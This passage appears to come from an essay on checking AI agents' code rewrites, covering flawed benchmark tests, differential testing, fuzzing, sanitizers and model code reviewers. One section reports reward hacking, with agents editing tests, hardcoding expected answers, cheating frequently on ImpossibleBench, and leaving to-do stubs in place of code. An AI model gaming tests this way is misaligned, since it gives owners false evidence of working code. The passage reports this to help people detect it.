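A difference isn't always a mistake, so the researchers studied 77 of these patches by hand. They classified 22 as certainly wrong and 4 as correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because the bug report doesn't specify what the program should do where the patches differ. From this sample, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. The true share could be considerably higher if many of the undecided patches were also wrong.

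Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the reported problem but broke something else. In one example, the mathematics library SymPy raised an error when a user tried to create a point with automatic simplification switched off, because it misidentified the coordinates as imaginary numbers. The developer corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever simplification was off, which removed the error but also allowed points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The benchmark's tests covered only whether ordinary points worked again.

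The differences came from extra changes in 21 of the 77 patches and from missing changes in 4. Agents often added a check or handled a case that the developer had left alone. This may be harmless or even welcome in a bug fix, but in a port it changes the old program's behaviour, which some users may depend on.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, used human review as a stricter standard than tests in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without being told where the patches came from. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them.

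That 68% shows how much such decisions vary, so METR measured the models against it instead of 100%. Even then, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when tests did. Maintainers wouldn't have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers gave three kinds of reasons: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the problem at all. Poor code quality is less serious for users than the other two, but it matters more to an owner who has to change the code for years. Carlini's compiler had excellent test results while new features were often breaking old ones, and an experiment that ends with the first passing version would miss such breakage.

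METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may write better code. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' automatic checks. The rate of one half is therefore a poor guide to what agents do now, particularly in a project like Bun's, where reviewers sent work back many times. The study still shows that maintainers' judgments can differ widely from test results, even on tiny changes. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, while Bun's merge added a million.

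### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 hadn't reliably solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

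About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, have faulty tests. The rate is higher among the problems that good models keep failing, because even a good model tends to fail when the tests are faulty. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement.

OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and found 200 broken tasks, while five engineers separately reviewed each task and found 249. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

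Some of the tests required details, such as a particular way of implementing a feature, that the task description never mentioned. Some descriptions left out a requirement or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers found this last fault in 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice as often as the agents did. OpenAI doesn't discuss why, but a missing check is probably harder to notice than one that fails.

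The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of those passes must have been on broken tasks. With the lower count of broken tasks, the minimum is 56. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. In others, a model may have guessed the unstated detail or remembered it from its training data, since these are public projects.

An overly strict test can lead agents to spoil correct code during a rewrite. To pass Bun's test with 25,000 nested levels, for example, an agent could have added an artificial limit to the new parser. Somebody has to decide whether a failing test describes something users need, because the test doesn't show that.

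### Satisfying the test without doing the job

An agent can sometimes pass a test without writing the code the test is supposed to check. It can edit the test, or write a function that recognises the tested input and returns the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent gets credit for an unintended result.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often AI agents cheat on tests by giving them tasks that no honest solution can pass. Suppose an agent is told to write a function that adds two numbers, but the test passes only if the function returns 5 for 2 and 2. An honest agent fails the test or reports the contradiction. Every pass therefore proves cheating, and nobody has to infer the agent's intent from its code. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger ones generally did so more often.

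A high rate on these tasks doesn't mean that agents cheat equally often when a task has an honest solution. But OpenAI's audits show that real projects contain tests that conflict with what users need, and a rewrite with thousands of test files will probably include a few. The result for stronger models is more worrying for owners, because it means they can't assume the next model will solve the problem.

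Farrukh and colleagues saw a related behavior during translation. Their outline marked each unfinished function with a standard Rust placeholder, which the agents had to replace with working code. Some open models replaced it with only a to-do comment, so the researchers added an automatic check for such comments. Bun's agents took the same kind of shortcut when they wrote stubs.

Code can also fit its tests too closely without any attempt to cheat. Ibrahimzada and colleagues cite work by Ahmed and colleagues on SWE-bench, in which 21.8% to 33.0% of the patches that passed generated tests failed the benchmark's own tests. The agents may have made an honest attempt in most of these cases. They stopped once their code passed the tests they had, which checked too little.

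Making the tests read-only prevents an agent from editing them, but the agent can still write code that recognises a tested input. Hiding the tests prevents both, but it also removes the error messages that Bun's agents relied on to work out what to fix. One compromise is to show the agents most of the tests and hide the rest.

### Holding back tests from a rewrite

Rewrites have a great advantage over bug fixes because reviewers can compare the new program with the old one. Wang, Pradel and Liu couldn't judge 51 of their 77 patches, because a bug report describes one failure and leaves most other behaviour open. In a rewrite, reviewers can check how the old program behaves in each of those cases, though that behaviour may be a bug that the owner wants to remove. An old program would also provide a comparison for many of the badly specified tasks that OpenAI found.

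Most rewrites by agents don't make full use of this advantage. Bun's agents could see the tests throughout and kept working until all 60,624 passed, so that result doesn't show how the code would do on tests they hadn't seen. The team could have removed a tenth of the tests, about 6,000, before the work began and run them only after all the others passed. If nearly all of them had then passed at the first attempt, this would have been good evidence that the agents had translated the program and hadn't just written code to pass the tests they could see.

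A reserve of hidden tests works only once, because it becomes part of the visible suite when the agents start fixing its failures. An owner who wants to measure progress several times therefore needs several reserves. Public tests are also hard to hide completely, since a model may have been trained on them. Ibrahimzada and colleagues think their benchmark programs were probably in their model's training data, and the same could be true of Bun's suite. Tests that a company has never published don't have this problem.

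Hidden tests also miss cases that the people who wrote them overlooked. Holding back part of Bun's suite wouldn't have exposed any of the four kinds of regression that Sumner describes. In the SWE-bench study, the developers' complete suites missed more than four fifths of the differences that PatchDiff found. To find these faults, somebody has to produce inputs that the developers never thought of and run both programs on them.

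## Running old and new programs side by side

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, describes its use on C compilers at the computer company DIGITAL and notes that identical behaviour matters when a new implementation replaces old software. Google's engineers also run two versions of a program on the same input, according to Gulzar, Zhu and Han in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*. The method takes little human effort because nobody has to work out the right answer for each input. A machine can try millions of inputs, and people only look at those where the outputs differ.

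A project's own tests can miss many errors that a side-by-side comparison could find, even in programs that resemble a small runtime. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, had agents translate six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Every translation passed all the tests the agents were given, but the translations passed between 62% and 92% of separate tests that the agents never saw.

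### One comparison, step by step

Suppose agents port a Python program that draws maps to Rust. The map has columns two metres wide, and one function finds the column for a position given in whole metres. The Python code is `position // 2`, and the agents write `position / 2` in Rust. Both divide and return a whole number, but Python rounds down and Rust rounds towards zero:

| Position | Python | Rust |
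|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| −8 | −4 | −4 |
| −7 | −4 | −3 |

Tests with positions of zero or more always pass, and so do tests with even negative positions. A comparison of the two programs would find the fault like this:

1. Generate inputs. A quarter of all 64-bit integers are both negative and odd, so 20 random ones would miss the fault only about 0.3% of the time. If the generator draws only from 0 to 1,000, it will never find the fault.
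2. Run both versions on each input, with the same files and settings.
3. Remove permitted differences. If both programs print the current time, for example, the tool deletes it from both outputs.
4. Compare everything that remains, including error messages and any files the programs wrote.
5. Shrink the failing input. Suppose the programs first disagree on a list of 500 positions. The tool deletes positions and moves the others closer to zero, and keeps each change only if the programs still disagree. It ends with the single position −1, where Python gives −1 and Rust gives 0.
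6. Decide which version is right. The Rust version puts the positions −1, 0 and 1 in the same column, while every other column has two positions. Rust is therefore wrong here, and the agents should use its `div_euclid` function, which rounds down when the divisor is positive.

The last step depends on what the program is for. If the function halved a debt instead, rounding towards zero might be what the owner wants, and the old version could be the faulty one.

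### When the filter hides the fault

The outputs of two correct programs can differ in timestamps, random identifiers, memory addresses and the order of hash table entries. One way to filter out these differences is to run the old version twice on each input and ignore whatever changes between the two runs. Diffy, a tool that Twitter released in 2015, does this.

Every filter can also hide a fault. If the tool sorts both outputs before comparing them, it can't detect that the new program orders its output differently, and some users may depend on the order. Kling's byte-for-byte comparison in Ladybird needed no filter because the front end always produces exactly the same output for the same input.

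Comparisons of old and new programs can be too lenient. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) tested code released by eleven research systems that translate C into Rust with language models, using the original C as the reference for correct behavior. It found 160 defects in 126 translations, and 93 of the defects caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations.

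One of these was a translation of the compression program bzip2. Every file it produced began with 5,000 zero bytes, which made the ordinary bzip2 program reject it. The system's check missed this because it ran the file through a recovery tool for damaged archives before unpacking it, and the tool removed the zeros. Another system ran a test program that printed a failure message but exited with the code for success, and the system read only the exit code.

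Lenient comparisons were rare, though. For 81 of the 86 translations, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that would expose the defect. One function should have calculated the nth hexagonal number, n(2n − 1), but the Rust version calculated n². The formulas agree for 0 and 1, and differ from 2 onwards. The translation system, VERT, recorded the function as passing two checks. The released version of one check was set up to use only 0 and 1, and a mistake stopped it before it reached the comparison. The other check replayed saved inputs, but VERT's developers had released none for this function.

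Another system's compression program had passed a million random inputs, each at least 10 characters long. It failed on an empty file.

### Inputs that get past the front door

Random characters make poor test inputs for a complicated program. McKeeman found that a compiler given random text rarely got past its first stage, the lexer. His team therefore built generators that produced valid words, then grammatical programs, and eventually programs that compiled and ran. Csmith, one of the tools that exposed faults in Carlini's compiler, also generates C programs that run.

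Tests can vary a program's settings as well as its other inputs. The first time McKeeman's team generated compiler options at random, the compiler under test failed to compile its own header files. Developers didn't always welcome such findings, and a typical response was "Nobody would do that". A team with a long list of customer complaints may, understandably, not want a tool that adds to it. This objection is weaker for a rewrite, because the old program's users have had years to do things that nobody expected.

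A generator must also produce inputs that meet the function's requirements. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) later re-tested VERT in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* and found 120 false alarms. More than half arose because VERT gave functions invalid inputs, such as an array and an incorrect value for its length.

Coverage-guided fuzzing, which the Bun team uses on its parsers, automates part of the search for good inputs. Suppose a program crashes only if a file starts with four particular bytes. There are about 4.3 billion possible combinations, so random guessing could take billions of attempts. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, a file with the right first byte makes it run a line of code that no earlier file had reached. The fuzzer detects this, keeps the file and changes it further. Each byte has only 256 possible values,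 so the fuzzer can find all four in thousands of attempts.

A fuzzer needs a harness to find wrong answers as well as crashes. The harness is a small program that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into arguments, calls the old and new functions with them, and compares the results. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes a translation system that uses such a harness. When the fuzzer finds a difference, the system sends the input back to the language model so the model can correct the code. If the fuzzer finds no difference within a time limit, the system counts the translation as a success, so the result depends partly on how long the fuzzer runs.

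Agents can also improve the fuzzer. In *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025), one agent translates a C program into Rust while another keeps adapting a fuzzer to find inputs on which the two versions behave differently.

There is some evidence that differential fuzzing works when the fuzzer compares the full output. FLOURINE, one of the systems Hassnain re-tested, used this method, and its log showed that the fuzzer had rejected all six defective files Hassnain found. The files were still released because the public collection included rejected first drafts instead of the accepted versions.

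### Many inputs at once

Fuzzing tries one input after another, while symbolic execution runs a program on a symbol that stands for many inputs. For the map function, the symbol x can be any whole number, and the result is a formula containing x. At each condition that depends on x, the tool follows both branches and records what must be true of x on each. A solver, which is a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas, can then look for an x where the old and new results differ. Here it would find a negative odd number, even if nobody had thought to test one.

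*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) uses symbolic execution to compare C functions with their Rust translations. It compiles both to LLVM's intermediate code so that the same tool can execute them. It then compares the shapes of the resulting formulas, which is simpler than using a solver. Formulas with different shapes can still be equal, so a reported difference does not prove that the translation is wrong.

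One of the bugs it found was in a function that reads the first character of a text in UTF-8. Given the hexadecimal bytes C2 41, which aren't valid UTF-8, both versions returned −1 to signal an error. The C version also stored the first byte, C2, for the caller to use, but the Rust version stored 02, a half-decoded value. The library's tests didn't catch the difference because they checked only the −1.

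Bai and Palit tested Rust translations of five C codebases containing 176 functions. GPT-4o, the most successful of the four models, produced code that compiled for 158 functions, and 72% of the outputs had the same formula as in C. Across all four models, they found 20 functions with subtle bugs and 17 with simple ones, such as an empty body. They checked the warnings for two of the codebases by hand, and about one in eight was a false alarm.

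Symbolic execution gets slow when a program has many loops and conditions, because each can multiply the number of paths to follow. RustAssure stops after three hours per function. It also replaces calls to other functions with unknown values, so it can miss faults in how functions work together. Hassnain found such a fault in the released translation of libcsv, a library for reading tables. With a certain option on, the C version distinguishes an empty field from an empty pair of quotation marks, and the Rust version doesn't. The library passes each field to a function supplied by the user, and RustAssure replaces that call. Bai and Palit had reviewed their libcsv translations by hand and noticed no bugs that their system had missed.

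Kim and colleagues ran RustAssure on 519 translated programs averaging only 13 lines. RustAssure found no difference in 147, reported a difference in 74, and gave no result for 298. The researchers' own tool, which tries to prove that a translation is correct, succeeded on 68 of those 74. Kim and colleagues were testing a competitor, and RustAssure's developers might have got better results. Still, a tool that often gives no result for programs this short is far from being able to compare two versions of Bun.

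### Replaying what users really sent

A service that is already running has a ready supply of realistic inputs. Its owner can record the requests users send, along with the old version's replies, then send the same requests to the new version and compare. This works well for requests that only read data. Several things make it harder for the rest:

- Writes. Replaying an order could charge a customer twice. The tester therefore gives the new version its own copy of the database, restored to its state at the start of the recording.
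- Outside services. A stand-in for the payment company can return the recorded replies. But it has no reply ready if the new version asks for something the old one never did.
- Time. A login that was valid during the recording may have expired by the replay, so the tester has to set the new version's clock back.
- Simultaneous requests. If two customers try to buy the last seat, either may get it, and the replay can give it to the other one without being wrong.

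Recordings can also contain passwords and personal data, which the owner has to protect or remove.

Replay could have caught the flaw in vinext that sent one user's profile to later visitors. In a recording from a busy site, many users would have requested their profiles at the same address. Next.js would have sent each user a different page, but vinext would have sent them all the first user's page. Replay probably wouldn't have exposed the login check that visitors could bypass with `/%2561dmin`, because hardly anyone except an attacker requests such an address.

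To test a runtime this way, the tester would have to run a whole service on the old and new versions of the runtime and replay its requests to both. This checks only the runtime functions that the service uses, so the tester would need recordings from many different programs to cover most of Bun.

### Sanitizers and Miri

Two programs can return the same answers while one of them corrupts its own memory. To detect this, programmers build a test version with a sanitizer, which is a set of checks that the compiler inserts. AddressSanitizer marks released memory and the space around each block as off limits, and stops the program if it accesses either. ThreadSanitizer checks for data races, in which two threads access the same data without coordination and at least one of them writes. Sanitizers work well with fuzzing, because the fuzzer supplies unusual inputs and the sanitizer exposes errors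 that might not show in the program's output.

Sanitizers can also show when the old program is unfit to be an oracle. C and unsafe Rust have undefined behaviour, meaning operations for which the language guarantees no particular result. *Miri* (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026) describes a short Rust program that reads a number from memory it never filled, then checks whether the number is below, equal to or above zero. When compiled with optimisation, the program reports that none of the three is true. If an input triggers similar behaviour in a C program, the output for that input depends on the compiler, and a translation can't be expected to match it.

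Hassnain therefore counted a difference only if the C program passed the sanitizers on that input and gave the same result at three optimisation levels. This rule is sensible for comparing translations, but an owner should still look at the excluded cases, because each may reveal a bug in the old program that has been affecting users.

Miri, an interpreter for Rust, checks programs more thoroughly than a sanitizer can. It carries out a program's steps itself instead of compiling them for the processor, so it can track details that a normal run discards, such as which bytes the program has filled and which block of memory each pointer may use. Jung and colleagues describe it as the first tool that can find essentially all undefined behaviour in a Rust program, provided the program always runs the same way. It successfully ran more than 70% of the tests from over 100,000 Rust libraries.

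Like a sanitizer, Miri checks only the code that a test runs. In a trial reported in *Yuga* (2023), Miri caught all 27 planted memory bugs when the researchers supplied code that triggered them, and none when they didn't. *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) reports that Miri runs programs several orders of magnitude slower than normal, which is too slow for large applications that combine Rust with C or C++.

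Bun is such an application, and Miri has only limited support for foreign code. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) combined Miri with a second interpreter that could run the foreign code, and found 46 problems in 37 libraries. Bun's team can use Miri on the parts written purely in Rust, but it has to rely more on sanitizers and review at the boundary with C, where the port's agents nearly released the same pipe twice.

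### Making a rare failure repeatable

Threads are a further problem because their timing varies from run to run. Miri imitates this variation with a random number generator that starts from a chosen number, the seed. Changing the seed changes the order of events, and a run can be repeated by reusing its seed. Jung and colleagues show a small program with a fault that appears with only about a quarter of the seeds. Testing with 16 random seeds would miss that fault about 1% of the time, but even testing with 10,000 would probably miss a fault that appears with one seed in a million.

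Deterministic simulation applies the same idea to a whole system. The developers replace the real clock, network and disks with simulated ones, and run all the parts of the system in a single thread. The simulator uses a seed to decide which part runs next, which messages get lost, and when a machine crashes or a disk fails. If a run with seed 48,213 fails, a developer can use that seed to repeat the failure exactly, add more logging, and check whether a fix works. Simulated time also passes quickly, because the simulator can skip ahead whenever every part is waiting.

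FoundationDB, a database that spreads its data over many machines, is the best-known example of this method. Its developers built the simulator before the database. TigerBeetle, a financial transactions database written in Zig, is also tested this way, with a simulated cluster.

Both teams designed their software for simulation from the start. Every part of the program has to get the time, random numbers and network messages through the simulator, and one overlooked call to the real clock can make runs unrepeatable. Adding simulation support to an old runtime with its own threads and several C and C++ libraries would be a large project in itself.

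The old program is also less useful here for checking the new one's results. The two versions take different steps, so the same seed leads to different orders of events and possibly to different valid results. Developers instead check rules that must hold in every run, such as the rule that the database never loses a write it has confirmed. For a rewrite, someone would first have to work out the rules the old program followed.

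### Faults that survive a comparison

Comparing two programs reveals differences only on the inputs tested. To estimate how much the re-test had missed, Hassnain planted bugs in translated programs. The re-test caught 91% of them in the best case, but only 20% in a set of Unix commands, despite 8,574 test cases. Most of the bugs it missed in the Unix commands were in code that no input reached. Because the re-test can miss bugs, the 160 defects are a minimum.

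Some differences appear only on inputs so extreme that almost no test would include them. Kim and colleagues found one between a C program and its Rust translation that only a file of more than 4 GB would reveal. The C program stored the length of a text in a 32-bit number. For a text of 4,294,967,299 bytes, the number wrapped around to 3, so the program processed only the first three characters. The Rust translation tried to process the whole text and crashed.

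Other faults take time to appear. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds reaches its limit after 49.7 days, so two programs could agree for seven weeks before one of them failed. Testers can sometimes shorten the wait. For example, the Linux kernel starts a 32-bit clock counter near its limit so that it overflows five minutes after the machine starts. But this helps only with counters that somebody has thought of, and slow leaks and memory fragmentation are harder to speed up.

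The two versions may also share a fault, such as the filename-table index that Bun's port copied or a bug in a C library that both use.

The two versions can also differ because the old program was wrong. In 12 of Hassnain's 160 defects, the Rust version differed from the C because it followed a bug fix or a recorded expected output. These still count as defects because the study uses the C program as the standard for correct behaviour. If Bun's team had compared its two versions, the 128 old bugs that the port fixes could also have shown up as differences. An owner can list the intended changes and filter them out, but a filter that is too broad may also hide an unintended change in the same function.

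Someone has to make these decisions, and there can be many. Hassnain used a language model to group the differences and decide which to exclude, then labelled a sample of 12 without seeing the model's answers. Hassnain and the model disagreed on whether two of them should count. A further run showed that one of those two was a real defect, which the original sorting had excluded.

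## Review by other models and by people

A reviewer can find a fault without an input that triggers it. Only an unusually large project would have exposed the placeholder in Bun's filename table, but anyone who read the line could see the comment marking it. Bun's two model reviewers still let it through, perhaps because the plan left such values for a later phase. The value of review therefore depends on how many faults the reviewers find and what happens to their findings.

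### What share of faults model reviewers find

To measure this, researchers need changes known to contain a fault. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with bugs that developers had fixed in open-source Python projects. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and had model reviewers examine that pull request. A reviewer succeeded if one of its comments identified the bug.

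The best of nine systems found about a third of the bugs in 174 of these pull requests. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although language models judged 78% of its comments useful. An owner therefore can't use how sensible a reviewer's comments are to judge how many bugs it misses.

The two best systems did better on severe bugs, finding nearly half of them. The researchers' own review systems could read the code but not run it, and the study didn't include the strongest models of 2026. But a language model had first removed the bugs it classified as impossible to spot from the code alone, which made the test easier. Bun's reviewers had a newer model and a Zig original to compare with, so they probably found a larger share, but Sumner hasn't published a figure.

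*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compares models as code reviewers on 50 pull requests in which people had noted 136 issues. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 56 of them (41%), while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger and more expensive model, made fewer comments and found only 30 (22%). One author works for VibeOps, which makes a review tool, but another organisation maintains the pull request set.

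The same models did much better on 100 bugs the researchers had planted in short pieces of code. Haiku scored 0.85 out of 1 on these and 0.07 on real bug fixes. The score combines the share of faults found with the share of comments that are right. The real gap is probably smaller, because the researchers generated the answer key for the real fixes automatically from the lines each fix changed. But planted bugs are usually small and familiar, so an owner who tests a reviewer with them should expect worse results on real code. Four of the five models also found none of the performance faults, such as a database query that returns far too many rows. A slow leak in a runtime might be just as hard for them to find.

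### False alarms

Haiku made 172 comments on the 50 pull requests, and 116 of them matched no issue that people had noted. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), which also used real pull requests, the best score on a similar combined measure was 19%. In a manual check of 100 false alarms from that study, many arose because the model had misunderstood the surrounding code, and in 13% the model didn't know the project's own conventions.

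Some apparent false alarms are correct. In *Pramana* (2026), the same reviewers had a false-alarm rate about 40 percentage points higher on one collection of supposedly correct programs than on another, partly because some programs in the first collection contained real faults that their tests had missed.

False alarms do more damage when an agent acts on them. In Bun's loop, a fixer applied the reviewers' findings, so a mistaken finding could turn a faithful translation into a faulty one. Even a justified alarm can lead to a wrong fix if the reviewer misdiagnoses the bug. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), when GPT-4o correctly rejected a program, it nearly always described the symptom correctly but identified the right type of bug only 58% to 71% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may diagnose bugs better.

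Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to disagree, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single experiment showed that the flaw didn't exist. A sensible rule for a rewrite would be to require reviewers who report a fault to supply an input that demonstrates it, at least for faults that don't depend on timing.

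### When two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of the faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. More generally, if each reviewer misses a share p of the faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

```
share missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)
```

The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as many as with independent misses. The table also shows the result for reviewers who miss two thirds of the faults, as the best systems in CR-Bench-v2 did:

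| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 67% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 56% |
| 1 | 20% | 67% |

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have nothing in common, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose two reviewers both find the easier half of the faults, and each independently misses 40% of the harder half. Each misses 20% of all faults, and both miss the same 8% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4). If all faults were equally hard to see, they would both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

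Correlated misses also make it hard to estimate how many faults remain. One method, borrowed from counting wild animals, multiplies the numbers of faults the two reviewers found and divides by the number they both found. If there are 100 faults, each reviewer finds 80 and their misses are independent, they have 64 in common, and 80 × 80 / 64 gives the correct total of 100. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they have 72 in common, and the estimate is 89. Between them they have found 88 faults, so the estimate implies that one is left when there are really 12.

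### Programs that failed together

The classic evidence that people working independently make the same mistakes comes from writing programs rather than reviewing them. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical systems safer with N-version programming, which means having separate teams write versions of the same program, running them all, and taking the majority's answer. The promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

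Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After the programs passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the cases right. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

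One shared fault occurred in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The points are on a line if the angle measured at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them.

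Knight and Leveson caution that the result comes from a single small problem, and that N-version programming may still be useful even if it's less reliable than the theory predicts. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents. It used five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

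Many of the failures had the same cause. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three instead. If two points are 10 units apart and the third is 1 unit above the middle of the line between them, the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Programs written by different agents in different languages made this mistake and often failed on exactly the same inputs.

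Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. A second or third model reviewer may likewise be worth adding, though the benefit would be smaller than a calculation assuming independent errors suggests.

There is also evidence that different models share mistakes in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared how models answered multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. This is a reason to doubt that better models will make more independent mistakes. The 60%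 can't serve as the r in the formula above, because answering multiple-choice questions is a different task from looking for faults in code.

### What might make reviewers less alike

One option is to have models from different companies review the code, as Kling did for LibJS. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude, including 10 code modules, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model in the test, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing companies.

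Song also measured how much the reviewers' findings overlapped. Two sessions with the same model shared 52% of their combined findings, and sessions with different models shared between 37% and 46%. This suggests that changing the model reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. However, this was a small study by a single author, and two thirds of the material was tutorials and presentation scripts.

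Bun's reviewers worked in separate sessions and didn't see the implementer's reasoning. In Song's data, a fresh session scored 1.5 points higher than one that had seen how the work was produced, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Hiding the original requirements from the reviewers raised the scores of two weaker models by 2 to 3 points and made almost no difference to GPT-5.4. Song didn't test whether those changes were statistically significant.

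A fresh session still uses the same model. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites research in which models acting as judges preferred their own answers, including on questions they had got wrong. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) conclude from a mathematical model that minor differences in human programmers' development environments would do little to reduce the faults they share.

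Selecting for diversity among solutions from several models may work better. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study of programming problems by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, in which this method recovered up to 95% of the benefit that perfectly independent models would have provided.

Reviewers could also have different tasks. In a port, one might compare the old and new code line by line, another could check only calls into C libraries, and a third could search for functions that look alike in the two languages but behave differently. This seems promising because each reviewer would have a reason to look where the others don't. None of these studies tests this approach on a port, but the software's owner could do so by recording which reviewer finds each fault.

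### How much people can read

People miss bugs too. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a study by McAleese and colleagues in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people working alone. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, but fewer when they worked with a person.

People also review code slowly, and a common rule of thumb is that careful review covers a few hundred lines an hour at most. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 5,000 hours, or 32 months of full-time work, to read the 1,009,272 lines that Bun's merge added. At 400 lines an hour, it would take 16 months. Comparing each line with the Zig original would take longer.

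Ten people reading 200 lines an hour, the slower speed, could finish the review in about three months. At $100 an hour, the review would cost $250,000 to $500,000 depending on reading speed, or up to about three times what the models cost. It would be harder to find ten people who know the program well enough and to keep them attentive for three months while the code changes. An owner can also start with the riskiest parts. One person could read Bun's 27,000 lines of unsafe code in about 135 hours at 200 lines an hour, though the Rust Binder flaw shows that judging an unsafe block can require knowledge of the rest of the program.

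Companies that produce more code with AI seem to read a smaller share of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Ten months later, the average developer's monthly pull requests had risen from 21 to 44. The total number of pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so the average reviewer had twice as many to review.

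| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with written comments by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. The company kept up by approving more code without discussing it, and perhaps without reading it.

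The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, and AI-written changes did not seem to need unusually many bug fixes soon afterwards. However, He et al. note that such measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other companies may see smaller effects.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically 8 points lower for pull requests with such signs, but this gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for who had contributed the code. The rate was lowest for developers who run fleets of agents, as Sumner did with 64 at a time. It fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

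### Can people still repair the code?

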